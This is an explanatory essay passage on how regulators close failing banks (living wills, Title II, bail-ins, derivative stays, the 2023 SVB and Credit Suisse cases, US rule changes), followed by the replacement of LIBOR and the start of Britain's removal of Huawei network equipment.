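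The FDIC has since tried to make it possible to sell larger banks quickly. In April 2025 it waived parts of the plans it requires from them, so that it could concentrate on the information needed to sell a bank over a weekend or to run it for a short period while marketing it (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). In December 2025 it published eleven sample documents, including sale contracts, so that bidders could study the terms before a crisis. Its chairman, Travis Hill, has called the current criteria for bidders "too restrictive when it comes to large failures" (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process*, 2025).

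### Living wills and the mapping of critical functions

The weekend routine does not scale to the largest banks. The Clark County closure took about 230 people for a bank with $446 million in assets. WVIA noted that the biggest troubled banks were about 6,000 times that size, and at the same ratio closing one would have taken 1.4 million people. Few banks could buy one that large, and any that did would become even harder to close.

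Before 2010, the law also limited FDIC takeovers to insured banks, but a giant financial group includes securities dealers and foreign subsidiaries as well. Susan Baker, an FDIC official, recalls in the FDIC's *Why You Should Care About Title II* (2024) that in 2008 officials "only had bad options". They could let such a group go into ordinary bankruptcy, as they did with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, or rescue it with public money.

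Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Title I requires the largest banking groups to write living wills, plans for how they could fail without wider damage. Each plan must show how the group could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly and in good order. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans and publish part of each. In October 2025 they released the public sections for 15 banks, ten of them foreign, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed, FDIC release ‘living wills’ for 15 large banks* (2025).

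Zhang finds it odd that Congress asked the largest banking groups to plan for bankruptcy when history had shown how badly it suits banks. The usual answer is that the biggest American groups now plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy and keep the bank beneath it open. That makes the plans more plausible, but the approach depends on the parent having enough money to repair the bank before customers lose confidence.

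Much of the practical work is finding out what the banking group does and what each part relies on. Planners list the critical functions, such as processing card payments or paying wages for employers. For each, they record which legal entity provides it and which staff, software, premises, contracts and payment-system memberships it needs. A large group often puts its computers and back-office staff in one company that serves all the others. If an authority sold the retail bank without knowing this, the bank's cards could stop working when it reopened.

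Once planners have found these links, the group can protect them. It can write proper contracts between its own companies, get suppliers to agree to keep working through a resolution, and give the service company enough cash to pay its staff for a while. Lehman had not done enough of this. Its London business sent its cash to New York every night, and when the group failed, the administrators in London had little money for wages.

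Living wills have also changed the groups themselves. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) credits them with simpler corporate structures, lists of businesses a failing group could sell, better estimates of the cash and capital its subsidiaries would need, and triggers that force managers to act early. The FDIC helped design the process and has reason to praise it, but a group with fewer legal entities is easier to take apart even if nobody follows its plan.

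### Taking over only the parent company

Title II of the Act lets the FDIC become receiver of a whole financial group when the group's bankruptcy would seriously harm American financial stability. This power is known as orderly liquidation authority. Two federal bodies must recommend its use, normally the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and the Treasury Secretary must then agree after consulting the President. No one has used it yet.

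The FDIC expects to apply it through a strategy called single point of entry, which it published in 2013. Only the parent company fails in law. The work would go in this order:

1. The FDIC becomes receiver of the parent and forms a temporary "bridge financial company".
2. It moves the parent's subsidiaries and other assets into the bridge. It leaves the shareholders and most of the parent's unsecured creditors behind.
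3. It uses the group's own resources to restore the subsidiaries' capital. If the parent has lent money to its bank, for example, cancelling the loan reduces the bank's debts and moves the loss up to the parent.
4. It replaces the most senior managers, keeps the staff who run essential operations, and borrows from a government fund if private lenders will not supply enough cash.
5. It sells or winds down parts of the group, so that what remains is smaller and easier to close.
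6. It gives the creditors shares or other securities in the successor company and ends the bridge. The FDIC expects the whole process to take nine months or longer.

Depositors and trading partners deal with the subsidiaries, which stay open. The parent can fail safely only if it does little except own the subsidiaries, so the Federal Reserve's "clean holding company" rules bar it from borrowing short-term from outsiders or trading derivatives with them.

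### A bail-in with numbers

Somebody still has to bear the losses. In a bail-in, an authority covers them by writing down a bank's debts or turning them into shares. Doing this to deposits would cause a run, so the largest banking groups must issue long-term debt that investors know will take losses right after the shareholders do. In 2016 the Federal Reserve set the minimum for this debt and equity together at 18% of risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily.

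Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000. It owes 800 in deposits and everyday operating debts and 140 in loss-absorbing debt, which leaves 60 in shareholders' equity. The bank then loses 110 on bad loans.

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 890 | 890 |
| Deposits and operating debts | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Loss-absorbing debt | 140 | 140 | 0 |
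| Equity | 60 | −50 | 90 |

The loss wipes out the equity of 60 and leaves 50 uncovered. The authority writes off 50 of the loss-absorbing debt and turns the other 90 into shares. The bank reopens with capital of 90 against assets of 890, about 10%, compared with 6% before the loss. The old shareholders have nothing, and the bondholders now own the bank through shares with a book value of 64% of what the bank owed them.

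If the bank had raised that 140 from depositors instead, it would owe 940 and have assets of 890. If they shared the shortfall equally, each depositor would lose about 5%, and few would leave their money in the bank while officials worked that out.

The FDIC would reach the same result in stages. On the first weekend, the bridge company would take over a group with assets of 890 and debts of 800, so it would immediately have 90 of capital. The bondholders' claims would stay in the receivership, and the bondholders would receive their shares months later, after the FDIC had valued the business.

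Valuation is a weak point because the authority must estimate the loss quickly. If the true loss is 150, capital falls to 50 against assets of 850, or just under 6%. A loss above 200 would reach depositors and ordinary suppliers. A bail-in also supplies no cash. Customers can still withdraw the 800 on Monday morning, even from a well-capitalised bank, so Title II provides a fund for temporary loans. The FDIC must recover that money from the failed group or, if that is not enough, from other large financial firms.

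### Stays on derivative contracts

Banks use derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency, to limit their risks. If one side fails, the other can normally terminate the contract and seize collateral. After Lehman's bankruptcy, its trading partners terminated most of its derivatives within weeks. When thousands of firms do this at once, the failed bank loses its protection against market movements, and the firms sell the collateral into a falling market.

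US law suspends trading partners' right to terminate their contracts with a failed bank until 5 p.m. on the business day after the FDIC becomes receiver. If the FDIC steps in on Friday evening, it has until Monday afternoon to move the contracts to a bridge company or another firm. It must move all of the bank's contracts with a given trading partner or none of them, so it cannot keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest. The pause is short because trading partners need to know quickly whether their contracts still exist so they can manage their own risks.

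Even after Congress passed the law, a court in London might not have applied an American pause on terminations to a contract under English law, and some contracts with a healthy subsidiary could still be terminated because its parent had failed. Since 2017, American regulators have made the largest banking groups write their contracts so that both sides accept the pause and give up most rights to terminate over a parent's failure.

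### What has to exist before the failure

Nearly all of this preparation costs money even in years when no bank fails. Loss-absorbing debt usually carries a higher interest rate than deposits, and someone has to keep the maps and records up to date. But an authority that finds something missing on a Friday evening can rarely supply it by Monday.

| Tool | What it needs beforehand | How its absence shows |
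|---|---|---|
| Weekend sale | Accurate loan and deposit records, approved bidders and time to inspect the bank | Friday comes with no buyer, and the FDIC must run the bank or pay out deposits |
| Deposit insurance | A funded insurer and records that link all of one customer's accounts | Customers queue at the doors while staff work out who has cover |
| Bridge bank | Power to charter it, managers ready to serve and suppliers who must keep working | Staff and customers leave before the FDIC can find a buyer |
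| Living will | An up-to-date plan and a structure simple enough to follow it | Officials are still learning how the group fits together after it has failed |
| Title II | A statute, a source of temporary cash and understandings with foreign regulators | Officials must choose between a rescue and a disorderly bankruptcy |
| Loss-absorbing debt | Enough long-term debt, sold to investors years earlier | Losses fall on depositors, the insurance fund or taxpayers |
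| Parent-only takeover | A parent with few debts of other kinds, and capital that can reach the subsidiaries | The parent's failure drags down healthy subsidiaries |
| Stay on derivatives | A law that suspends termination, and contracts that accept it abroad | Trading partners cancel in large numbers and sell the collateral |
| Map of critical functions | A current list of the people, systems and contracts behind each service | A payment service stops because someone closed or sold a company it relied on |

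## Why regulators set aside their bank closure plans in 2023

In March 2023 American and Swiss officials each faced the failure of a large bank, and each had the legal power to close it and a written plan for doing so. The Americans closed theirs but guaranteed deposits that the law left uninsured. The Swiss had a bail-in ready for Sunday 19 March, but that day they announced a takeover with public support instead.

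### Continental Illinois and Lehman Brothers

Both groups of officials knew what had happened in earlier crises. Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest American bank in 1984, and the FDIC insured only 15% of its deposits. Rumours that it might fail began on 7 May, and within ten days it had lost about 30% of its funding. It borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve and $4.5 billion from sixteen other banks, but the run continued. On 17 May regulators announced a rescue in which the FDIC and a group of banks supplied $2 billion of capital. The FDIC also promised to protect every depositor and creditor in full.

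In September 2008 officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go into bankruptcy. A money market fund, which savers had considered as safe as a bank account, could no longer pay back the usual $1 a share. The Federal Reserve had to support the whole market for such funds, and within weeks Congress authorised up to $700 billion to buy troubled assets.

Critics attacked the Continental rescue for years, but Lehman's bankruptcy did its damage within days. An official who is unsure whether to close a bank therefore has a strong reason to rescue it. The costs of a rescue arrive later and are spread across many people, while everyone knows who ordered a closure that went wrong.

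### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. At the end of 2022 it had $209 billion in assets and $192 billion in deposits, and more than 90% of the deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put over 40% of its assets into securities it meant to hold for years, which lost value as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

- Wednesday 8 March 2023: SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of about $21 billion of securities, and a plan to raise new capital.
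- Thursday 9 March: its shares fell 60%. Customers withdrew about $42 billion and were due to take out another $100 billion the next morning.
- Friday 10 March: California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC moved the insured deposits into a temporary bank. It told other depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest.
- Sunday 12 March: New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had $110 billion in assets. Federal officials announced that every depositor at both banks would have all their money on Monday.

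On Friday the FDIC followed its normal rule of choosing the option that cost its insurance fund least. On Sunday officials used an exception to that rule, which applies when the cheapest option would seriously harm the economy. The exception required the agreement of the Treasury Secretary and two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. Title II, the untried power to take over a whole financial group, needs the same approvals, so ease of approval cannot explain why officials chose the exception instead.

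Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, defended the guarantee of uninsured deposits to senators. "There would have been a contagion," he said, according to Axios' *Key takeaways from first major Silicon Valley Bank collapse hearing* (2023). The official announcement, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), stressed that shareholders and some creditors would get no protection, that senior managers had lost their jobs, and that a special charge on banks would cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors.

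The same evening, the Federal Reserve (2023) offered other banks loans of up to a year. It accepted government bonds and similar securities as collateral at face value, and the Treasury backed the programme with up to $25 billion. A bank could therefore borrow $100 against a bond with a face value of $100 that would sell for only $85, instead of selling it at a loss to pay depositors.

The FDIC later put the cost of the two failures at $18.5 billion, according to remarks reposted by Compliance Alliance. Of that, $15.8 billion went to covering uninsured deposits. SVB's share was about $14 billion, and it probably had around $130 billion of uninsured deposits left when it closed, so without that coverage its large depositors would have lost something like a tenth of their money. A start-up with wages to pay might have been hurt more by the delay in getting its money than by the loss.

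American regulators abandoned the rule that uninsured depositors share the losses, but they kept much of the rest of their plans for closing banks. Zhang goes further, writing that they "threw out the resolution playbook" even though SVB had submitted a living will in 2022. The living will proposed that the FDIC sell SVB whole or in pieces. The FDIC moved SVB and Signature into bridge banks, sold most of Signature within a week and sold SVB's deposits and loans to First Citizens within two weeks. SVB's parent company filed for ordinary bankruptcy on 17 March.

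SVB had also filed its plan only recently, in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. The plan was filed under an FDIC rule for insured banks, which is separate from the Dodd-Frank requirement for the largest banking groups. Signature had no plan on file because its first was not due until June 2023.

Title II would also have been little help, because it excludes insured banks and the FDIC could have used it only on SVB's parent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators, concluded in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that SVB and Signature would have benefited from long-term debt that could absorb losses. Regulators had not required either bank to issue any, so depositors were next in line for losses after the shareholders and a few creditors.

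Officials were also under pressure. The night before SVB closed, the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman called for a rescue. The next day, the investor David Sacks demanded on Twitter that officials "Stop this crisis NOW" and promise that all depositors would be safe.

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with about $230 billion in assets, did not fail until 1 May. By then the FDIC had a buyer, JPMorgan Chase, which took all the deposits, so uninsured customers lost nothing and officials did not need the emergency exception. The FDIC still expected to lose $13 billion.

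### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was one of Switzerland's two giant banks. In October 2022, after rumours on social media, clients withdrew as much as 12 to 15 billion francs a day, and the bank paid them from its own reserves. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun preparing for the bank's failure that summer with British and American authorities. It valued the bank twice for a bail-in, drafted the legal order and sent near-final documents to the foreign regulators on Saturday 18 March 2023.

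The bail-in would have wiped out the shareholders and turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares. The FSB reports that Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require.

Withdrawals had started again on 15 March, days after SVB failed. Credit Suisse turned to the central bank for up to 50 billion francs, while the central bank and FINMA announced that it met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday FINMA judged that it could not survive, because it was running out of cash. Officials had already rejected nationalisation. They chose a merger with UBS, the other giant, on these terms:

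- UBS gave Credit Suisse's shareholders 3 billion francs' worth of its own shares.
- The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans, half of it with a government guarantee.
- The government agreed to bear up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets, after UBS had borne the first 5 billion.
- FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off 16 billion francs of bonds that investors had bought knowing they might absorb losses.
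- An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal.

Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August. Taxpayers had carried the risk but did not end up paying.

Swiss officials said the merger would bring immediate certainty. They feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, would spread the panic. They also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse on its own, however much capital it had. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said winding up such a bank under the plan was legally possible but "the economic damage would be considerable". Jonathan Gould, now the US Comptroller of the Currency, cites her in arguing against living wills in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026).

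US securities law was another difficulty. Many of the bondholders were American, and US law treats turning their bonds into shares as a sale of securities. Credit Suisse would have needed an exemption from the registration rules. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion.

Officials may have overestimated the danger. The FSB interviewed 13 large investors that July, and they said markets had expected a bail-in and saw the trouble as specific to Credit Suisse. Most people interviewed by a Swiss expert group also thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably smaller than Swiss officials did. All of them spoke after the panic had passed, when calm judgement is easier.

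The merger also unsettled markets. Bondholders lost everything, while shareholders, who normally lose first, received 3 billion francs. Authorities in Britain, the European Union and Hong Kong had to issue statements to reassure holders of similar bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA lacked a sufficient legal basis for the write-off, and FINMA appealed.

The bail-in would also have needed emergency loans, since converting debt into shares brings in no cash. FINMA had prepared only a bail-in and had not planned for a sale, because it thought Credit Suisse was too large and complex to sell. When a buyer appeared, officials had to improvise the terms over a weekend.

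### Zhang's two explanations

Zhang's first explanation is that the American rules deal with one firm at a time, which suits cases where a bank's troubles are its own. In a general panic, customers of other banks worry about their own money, and an orderly closure elsewhere does not reassure them. Zhang argues that past panics were calmed by support for the whole system, such as deposit insurance in 1933, the Federal Reserve's lending to entire markets in 2008 and its loans to banks in 2023.

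His second explanation is that nobody wants to try an untested tool in a panic. In the first days, officials cannot tell whether the trouble will spread. No other bank of similar size had SVB's combination of uninsured deposits and bond losses. But rising interest rates had hurt every bank that held bonds, and depositors were already leaving some banks of that size. With the wider economy at stake and wealthy customers demanding a rescue, officials used methods that had worked before.

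The first explanation fits the American case better than the Swiss one. Zhang himself says that Credit Suisse's troubles were specific to that bank, so a firm-by-firm tool should have suited it. Even the American evidence is mixed, because officials announced the guarantee and the emergency loans on the same evening. Nobody can know whether the loans alone would have protected other banks if SVB's large depositors had taken a loss.

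Zhang also cites Continental Illinois as a case where action aimed at a single bank succeeded. The FDIC achieved this by promising to protect every creditor, so the case offers little evidence about whether officials can calm a run while imposing losses on creditors.

The second explanation fits both countries, and the problem gets worse each time officials avoid a bail-in. The tool remains untested, and investors who have watched officials avoid it expect a rescue next time, so the first real bail-in would be a greater shock.

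### Practising on smaller banks

Zhang proposes that regulators learn on banks that are large but not enormous. Congress now requires living wills from groups with at least $250 billion in assets. He would lower that threshold to about $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 groups, though he thinks the right figure is probably anywhere between $10 billion and $50 billion. Since 2010, regulators have closed 373 banks with less than $10 billion in assets without special treatment, so using the new tools on banks that small would convince nobody. If the figure is too high, regulators will seldom get any practice and will still be frightened when they do.

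His best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis, many of them from scratch. In the 2020 pandemic it launched thirteen in two months, using the earlier ones as templates.

The Federal Reserve got that practice by lending, which borrowers welcome. Closing a bank hurts people, and banks of the size Zhang has in mind seldom fail. Lowering the threshold alone would also not let the FDIC use Title II on them, because in calm times officials could hardly argue that the bankruptcy of a $25 billion group would seriously harm financial stability. Congress would have to change that test too, and Zhang thinks lawmakers are unlikely to act at all.

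Practice would mainly help with the problem in his second explanation. If he is right that firm-by-firm tools cannot calm a general panic, even experienced regulators would need to support the whole system.

### When officials did impose losses

Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, was running out of cash in June 2017. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared that it was failing or likely to fail. Overnight the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles such failures, wiped out the shareholders and the holders of its riskier bonds and sold the bank to Banco Santander for €1. Branches opened as usual on 7 June, and neither depositors nor taxpayers lost any money.

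Banco Popular is the best evidence that officials will use these powers on a large bank, but conditions were favourable. Markets were calm, Santander was willing to take the whole bank, and ordinary bondholders took no losses. The Board had planned a bail-in but chose a sale because it solved the shortage of cash at once. Less than three weeks later, Italy closed two banks in the Veneto region outside the EU procedure, spending about €4.8 billion and offering guarantees of up to €12 billion.

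SVB's British subsidiary, which had £11.6 billion in assets, lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours on Friday 10 March 2023. The Bank of England announced that day that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, in line with the closure plan. Potential buyers then came forward, and on Monday the Bank instead used its legal powers to transfer the business to HSBC for £1.

In Spain and Britain, a stronger bank was willing to take over the whole business by the next working day. Swiss officials feared that customers would leave a failed bank that reopened alone with new capital, and neither the Spanish nor the British case tested whether they would.

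The FSB nevertheless stood by the international rules. It argued that the Credit Suisse plan had given Swiss officials a workable alternative, since FINMA would have carried out the bail-in on 19 March if the merger talks had failed. Foreign regulators had confirmed that they would support the bail-in. The preparation also helped the merger, because officials had already drafted the emergency loan law that they then passed by decree.

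This is a fair defence of the preparation, but the FSB was judging a framework it had designed, and because the plan was never used, nobody can be sure that customers would have come back on Monday. A credible alternative should also have given the government a stronger bargaining position with UBS, yet UBS obtained generous terms, including a waiver of competition law. The FSB did recommend that authorities set up publicly known sources of emergency cash, prepare more than one way to deal with a failing bank and settle the securities-law questions in advance.

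### Switzerland after the merger

The merger left Switzerland with one giant bank, UBS, whose balance sheet was about twice the country's annual output. No domestic rival could buy UBS if it failed, so the method used in 2023 would not work again. Zhang thinks Switzerland cannot save its system for closing large banks, because UBS is the only large bank left and regulators cannot practise on it.

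The Swiss government has tried to make a closure more believable. In September 2023 it sent parliament a bill to put the state guarantee for emergency loans into permanent law. In June 2025 it proposed that UBS's Swiss parent bank hold enough capital to cover the full value of its foreign subsidiaries. The parent could then sell one at a low price in a crisis without weakening its own position. The government estimated that UBS might need up to $26 billion more capital, and UBS strongly objected.

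### Cutting the planning rules in the United States

American regulators have moved the other way. Gould, who also sits on the FDIC's board, told banking lawyers in January 2026 that neither Credit Suisse nor SVB had followed its plan. He said the plans came from "an extensive compliance exercise" and would be little use to anyone dealing with a failing bank. He wants to abolish the plans that the FDIC requires from individual banks, arguing that Congress never authorised them and that the FDIC should not ask banks to do its job. For the largest groups, whose plans Congress does require, he suggested a new filing every five to ten years.

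Gould knows the subject from drafting such plans for banks before he took office. He also has an institutional interest, because his agency supervises national banks and he objects to the FDIC's influence over them. He cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that the FDIC has spent at least $45 billion more than necessary on bank failures over fifteen years. Gould worries that planning contributed to the overspending, but he gives no evidence that it did.

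One of Gould's sources supports the opposite conclusion. The FDIC's inspector general found in December 2024 that the agency was not ready to handle the failure of large regional banks consistently well. According to Gould's footnote, the inspector general also called for better bank plans and attributed the problems partly to a pause in the planning requirement between 2018 and 2021 and a shortage of staff to review the plans.

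On 25 June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut the plans for individual banks. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main changes:

- Only banks with at least $100 billion in assets would file, up from $50 billion, which would release 16 of the 48 banks now covered.
- More than half of the required content would go, including imagined failures and the bank's own strategy for its closure.
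- The FDIC would no longer judge whether a plan is credible, and banks would no longer publish a section of it.
- Banks would have to add a map of their computer systems and the times of day when they stop processing payments. They would also list key staff who work for an affiliate as well.

Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, argues that the FDIC and the buyers decide how a bank is sold, so guesses the bank made years earlier are of little use. The 2023 failures partly support him. The FSB found that officials lacked ways to keep key staff and the information they needed to market a bank quickly. Several of the additions would fill such gaps. In the European Union, authorities already write the plans using information from banks.

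If regulators drop the banks' own analysis, banks would still describe how they rely on their affiliates but would no longer have to identify what might obstruct a separation, even though they know their own structure best. The FDIC would have to do that work, although the inspector general found it short of staff. The higher threshold would still cover SVB and Signature, but both had passed $100 billion only shortly before they failed, so a fast-growing bank could reach that size without having filed anything.

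The FSB has kept pressing for more preparation. *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, a note by the consultancy Patomak Global Partners, contrasts Gould's speech with an FSB report from the same month that prioritized emergency funding and cross-border bail-ins. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC reported no shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. Gould abstained from the vote to release the feedback and called the process "seriously flawed", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026).

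The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment on the June proposal. A companion proposal would adjust a bank's insurance premiums if the bank can fill an online data room for bidders within a set time and give the FDIC access to its systems. This would encourage banks to practise part of a sale, but the June proposal would end the FDIC's current expectation that banks take part in tests of their capabilities.

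## Replacing a part built into many contracts and networks: LIBOR and Huawei equipment

Regulators who close a bank or divide a telephone company deal with one organisation. Other entrenched systems are components that thousands of organisations have built into their own contracts or equipment. Nobody can close or divide such a component, so every user has to replace it. Regulators have finished replacing LIBOR, an interest rate that lenders around the world wrote into contracts. British and American operators are still removing equipment made by the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei.

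### A rate with almost no market behind it

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. Every working day, panels of banks submitted figures, and an administrator turned them into 35 rates, covering five currencies and seven loan periods from overnight to twelve months. Lenders used these rates so that the interest on a loan would follow the market. A company might pay three-month LIBOR plus 2%, and its bank would update the rate each quarter.

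An estimated $400 trillion of contracts once referred to LIBOR, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). That total is the sum of the amounts on which interest was calculated. The amounts owed were far smaller, because most of the contracts by value were derivatives, where the two sides usually exchange only the difference between two payments.

Traders had manipulated LIBOR in the years around the 2008 crisis, but better supervision could not fix a deeper problem. Banks had largely stopped borrowing in the way LIBOR was meant to measure. Bailey (2017) gave an extreme example in *The future of LIBOR*, when he was chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator responsible for LIBOR. For one of the 35 rates, about a dozen banks had made only fifteen suitable transactions between them in all of 2016. They filled the gap with their own judgement,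 which many of them wanted to stop doing. Bailey feared that if one bank left a panel, others would follow, and contracts would lose the figure that set their payments.

Users were not strongly attached to LIBOR. When Bailey's staff asked why they kept using it, the most common answers were that everyone else used it and that contracts on other rates were harder to trade. The first firm to leave would have faced these disadvantages alone, so firms waited for one another.

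### Setting an end date and moving it

On 27 July 2017 Bailey announced that the FCA would stop persuading or compelling banks to support LIBOR after the end of 2021. Most banks had told him that users would need four or five years to switch. European law did not let the FCA compel banks for that long, so the plan relied on all twenty panel banks agreeing to stay.

Bailey thought users would not start work on replacing LIBOR without an end date. Swiss banks had known for some time that their benchmark, TOIS, would not survive, but they began serious work on replacing it only after agreeing on an end date of 29 December 2017.

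People kept signing new LIBOR contracts despite the date. Exposure to the dollar version rose from $199 trillion in 2016 to $223 trillion by early 2021, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ARRC* (2021). ARRC is the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, a group of banks, investors and other firms that planned the American transition. The dollar rates were expected to be the hardest to replace, and in March 2021 the FCA confirmed that the main ones would continue until June 2023. *ARRC* (2021) estimates that 67% of the existing dollar exposure would mature by then, leaving about $74 trillion.

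The extra eighteen months therefore reduced the number of outstanding dollar LIBOR contracts without anyone amending one. This worked only because American supervisors also told banks to stop using the rate in new contracts by the end of 2021, its original end date.

| LIBOR rates | Banks stopped submitting | Last publication |
|---|---|---|
| Euro and Swiss franc | End of 2021 | End of 2021 |
| Yen: one, three and six months | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
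| Sterling: one and six months | End of 2021 | End of March 2023 |
| Sterling: three months | End of 2021 | 28 March 2024 |
| Dollar: overnight and twelve months | End of June 2023 | End of June 2023 |
| Dollar: one, three and six months | End of June 2023 | 30 September 2024 |

The remaining sterling, yen and dollar rates ended on time in 2021. The last three dollar rates ended two years and nine months late. Where a row of the table gives two different dates, the administrator published a temporary substitute between them, described below.

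### Naming the successor in the contract

British and American working groups had already chosen replacements by the time Bailey spoke. The British group picked SONIA, the average rate banks pay to borrow sterling overnight. The American group, ARRC, picked the rate on overnight dollar loans secured by US Treasury bonds, now called the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). Both rates are calculated from large numbers of real transactions, so they do not depend on a panel's judgement.

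The next job was to get the new rates into contracts. A fallback clause specifies what to use if the original rate is unavailable. Older contracts often had one, but it was written for a rate missing on a single day. Some clauses required the bank to ask other banks for quotes. Others required it to use the last published rate, which would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one if LIBOR ended for good. Three-month dollar LIBOR was about 5.5% when the panel closed, so a bond issued when rates were near zero could have been stuck at that level until it matured.

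ARRC wrote standard clauses that named the successor rate and the formula in advance. The derivatives trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), went further by publishing a protocol that a firm could sign once to amend its contracts with every other firm that had signed. Without it, 1,000 firms that all traded with one another would have needed 499,500 separate agreements (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2).

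Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many derivatives, converted the contracts they held from LIBOR to replacement rates. Most other dollar derivatives switched through the ISDA protocol when the dollar LIBOR panel ended, as FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* reports.

### One loan, before and after

Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2%. After the switch it pays SOFR, plus a fixed adjustment of 0.26161%, plus the same 2%. If SOFR is 5%, the new rate is 7.26161%. Dollar loans conventionally count 360 days in a year, so the interest for a 90-day quarter is:

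$10,000,000 × 0.0726161 × 90/360 = $181,540

The adjustment compensates the lender for the difference between the two rates. LIBOR was usually higher than SOFR, because someone who lends to a bank for three months without collateral might not get the money back. A lender at SOFR is repaid the next day and holds Treasury bonds in the meantime. If the parties had replaced LIBOR with SOFR without the adjustment, the company would have paid 7%, or $175,000, and the lender would have lost $6,540 every quarter. On $1 trillion of such loans, borrowers would have gained about $2.6 billion a year at their lenders' expense.

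ISDA's method set the figure at the median gap between the two rates over the five years to 5 March 2021, the day the FCA confirmed the end dates. A median gives little weight to a short crisis, such as the one in March 2020.

Because the adjustment never changes, it is fair only on average. If LIBOR would have been 0.1 percentage points above SOFR in some quarter, the company overpays by about $4,040. If a banking panic would have pushed LIBOR one percentage point above SOFR, the company saves about $18,460. Bailey had questioned why a borrower should pay more because banks looked riskier. But a panic can raise lenders' own borrowing costs while their income from the loan stays the same. Some American banks wanted a replacement that would rise with those costs, but the FCA opposed such "credit sensitive" rates.

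### Contracts that nobody could amend

Changing the interest rate on an American bond often requires the consent of every holder, and an issuer may not know who they all are. Congress dealt with these contracts in March 2022 through the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act. If a contract under American law had no workable fallback when the dollar panel ended, it moved automatically to a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve, based on SOFR. The Act voided fallback clauses that relied on bank quotes or on an old LIBOR figure, and it protected people who applied the new rate from lawsuits. It also made the 0.26161% adjustment law, phased in over a year for consumer loans.

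The Act rewrote private agreements without the parties' consent, a serious step for a legislature. Congress could justify this more easily because the formula kept payments close to what the parties had expected, and because contracts that already had a clear, usable fallback kept that fallback.

An American statute could not amend contracts under English law. For those, the FCA left the contracts alone and changed what LIBOR meant, a method Bailey had raised in 2017. It required the administrator to keep publishing some rates under the old name, now called synthetic LIBOR and calculated from the replacement rate plus the fixed adjustment. The company in the example would still have paid "three-month LIBOR plus 2%", but the published LIBOR figure would already have included the 0.26161%.

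Synthetic LIBOR was so convenient that firms might have kept using it indefinitely. The FCA therefore prohibited new use and announced end dates. Less than a month before the last date, the FCA's *Remaining synthetic US dollar LIBOR settings* (2024) repeated that the regulator would not compel publication beyond it, and the regulator kept to that.

### Huawei in British networks

In January 2020, Britain decided to limit Huawei's share of its 5G mobile networks. In July, it decided to remove all of Huawei's equipment from them by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it used, and Britain's cyber security agency had concluded that it could no longer manage the risks of the equipment. The government expected the ban to cost £2 billion, according to The Verge's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks, with total removal by 2027*, and left the operators to pay.

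Huawei's equipment was hard to separate from the rest of the network. An executive of BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, told the UK Parliament in July 2020 that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G radio network, and that 5G ran off the 4G core, the central system that routes traffic. Vodafone used a single manufacturer's equipment for 2G, 3G and 4G at each mast. A ban that covered only 5G could therefore mean replacing a lot of older equipment too.

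Telecoms Tech News reported that BT's chief executive, Philip Jansen, had said he would ideally want seven years to remove Huawei from 5G but could probably do it in five. The government allowed almost seven and a half years. Ministers argued that a faster timetable would cost more and might disrupt mobile service. That was plausible, but the argument relied heavily on information from firms that would have to pay for the work. BT estimated its costs at £500 million for both the January limit and the later ban, so the estimate was probably rough.

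The ban became a legal duty only in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 operators. UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists the main dates:

- Immediately: no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks.
- 28 January 2023: none at sites significant to national security.
- 31 October 2023: no more than 35% of the full-fibre broadband network, moved from July.
- 31 December 2023: none in the network core, moved from January.
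- End of 2027: none in 5G networks.

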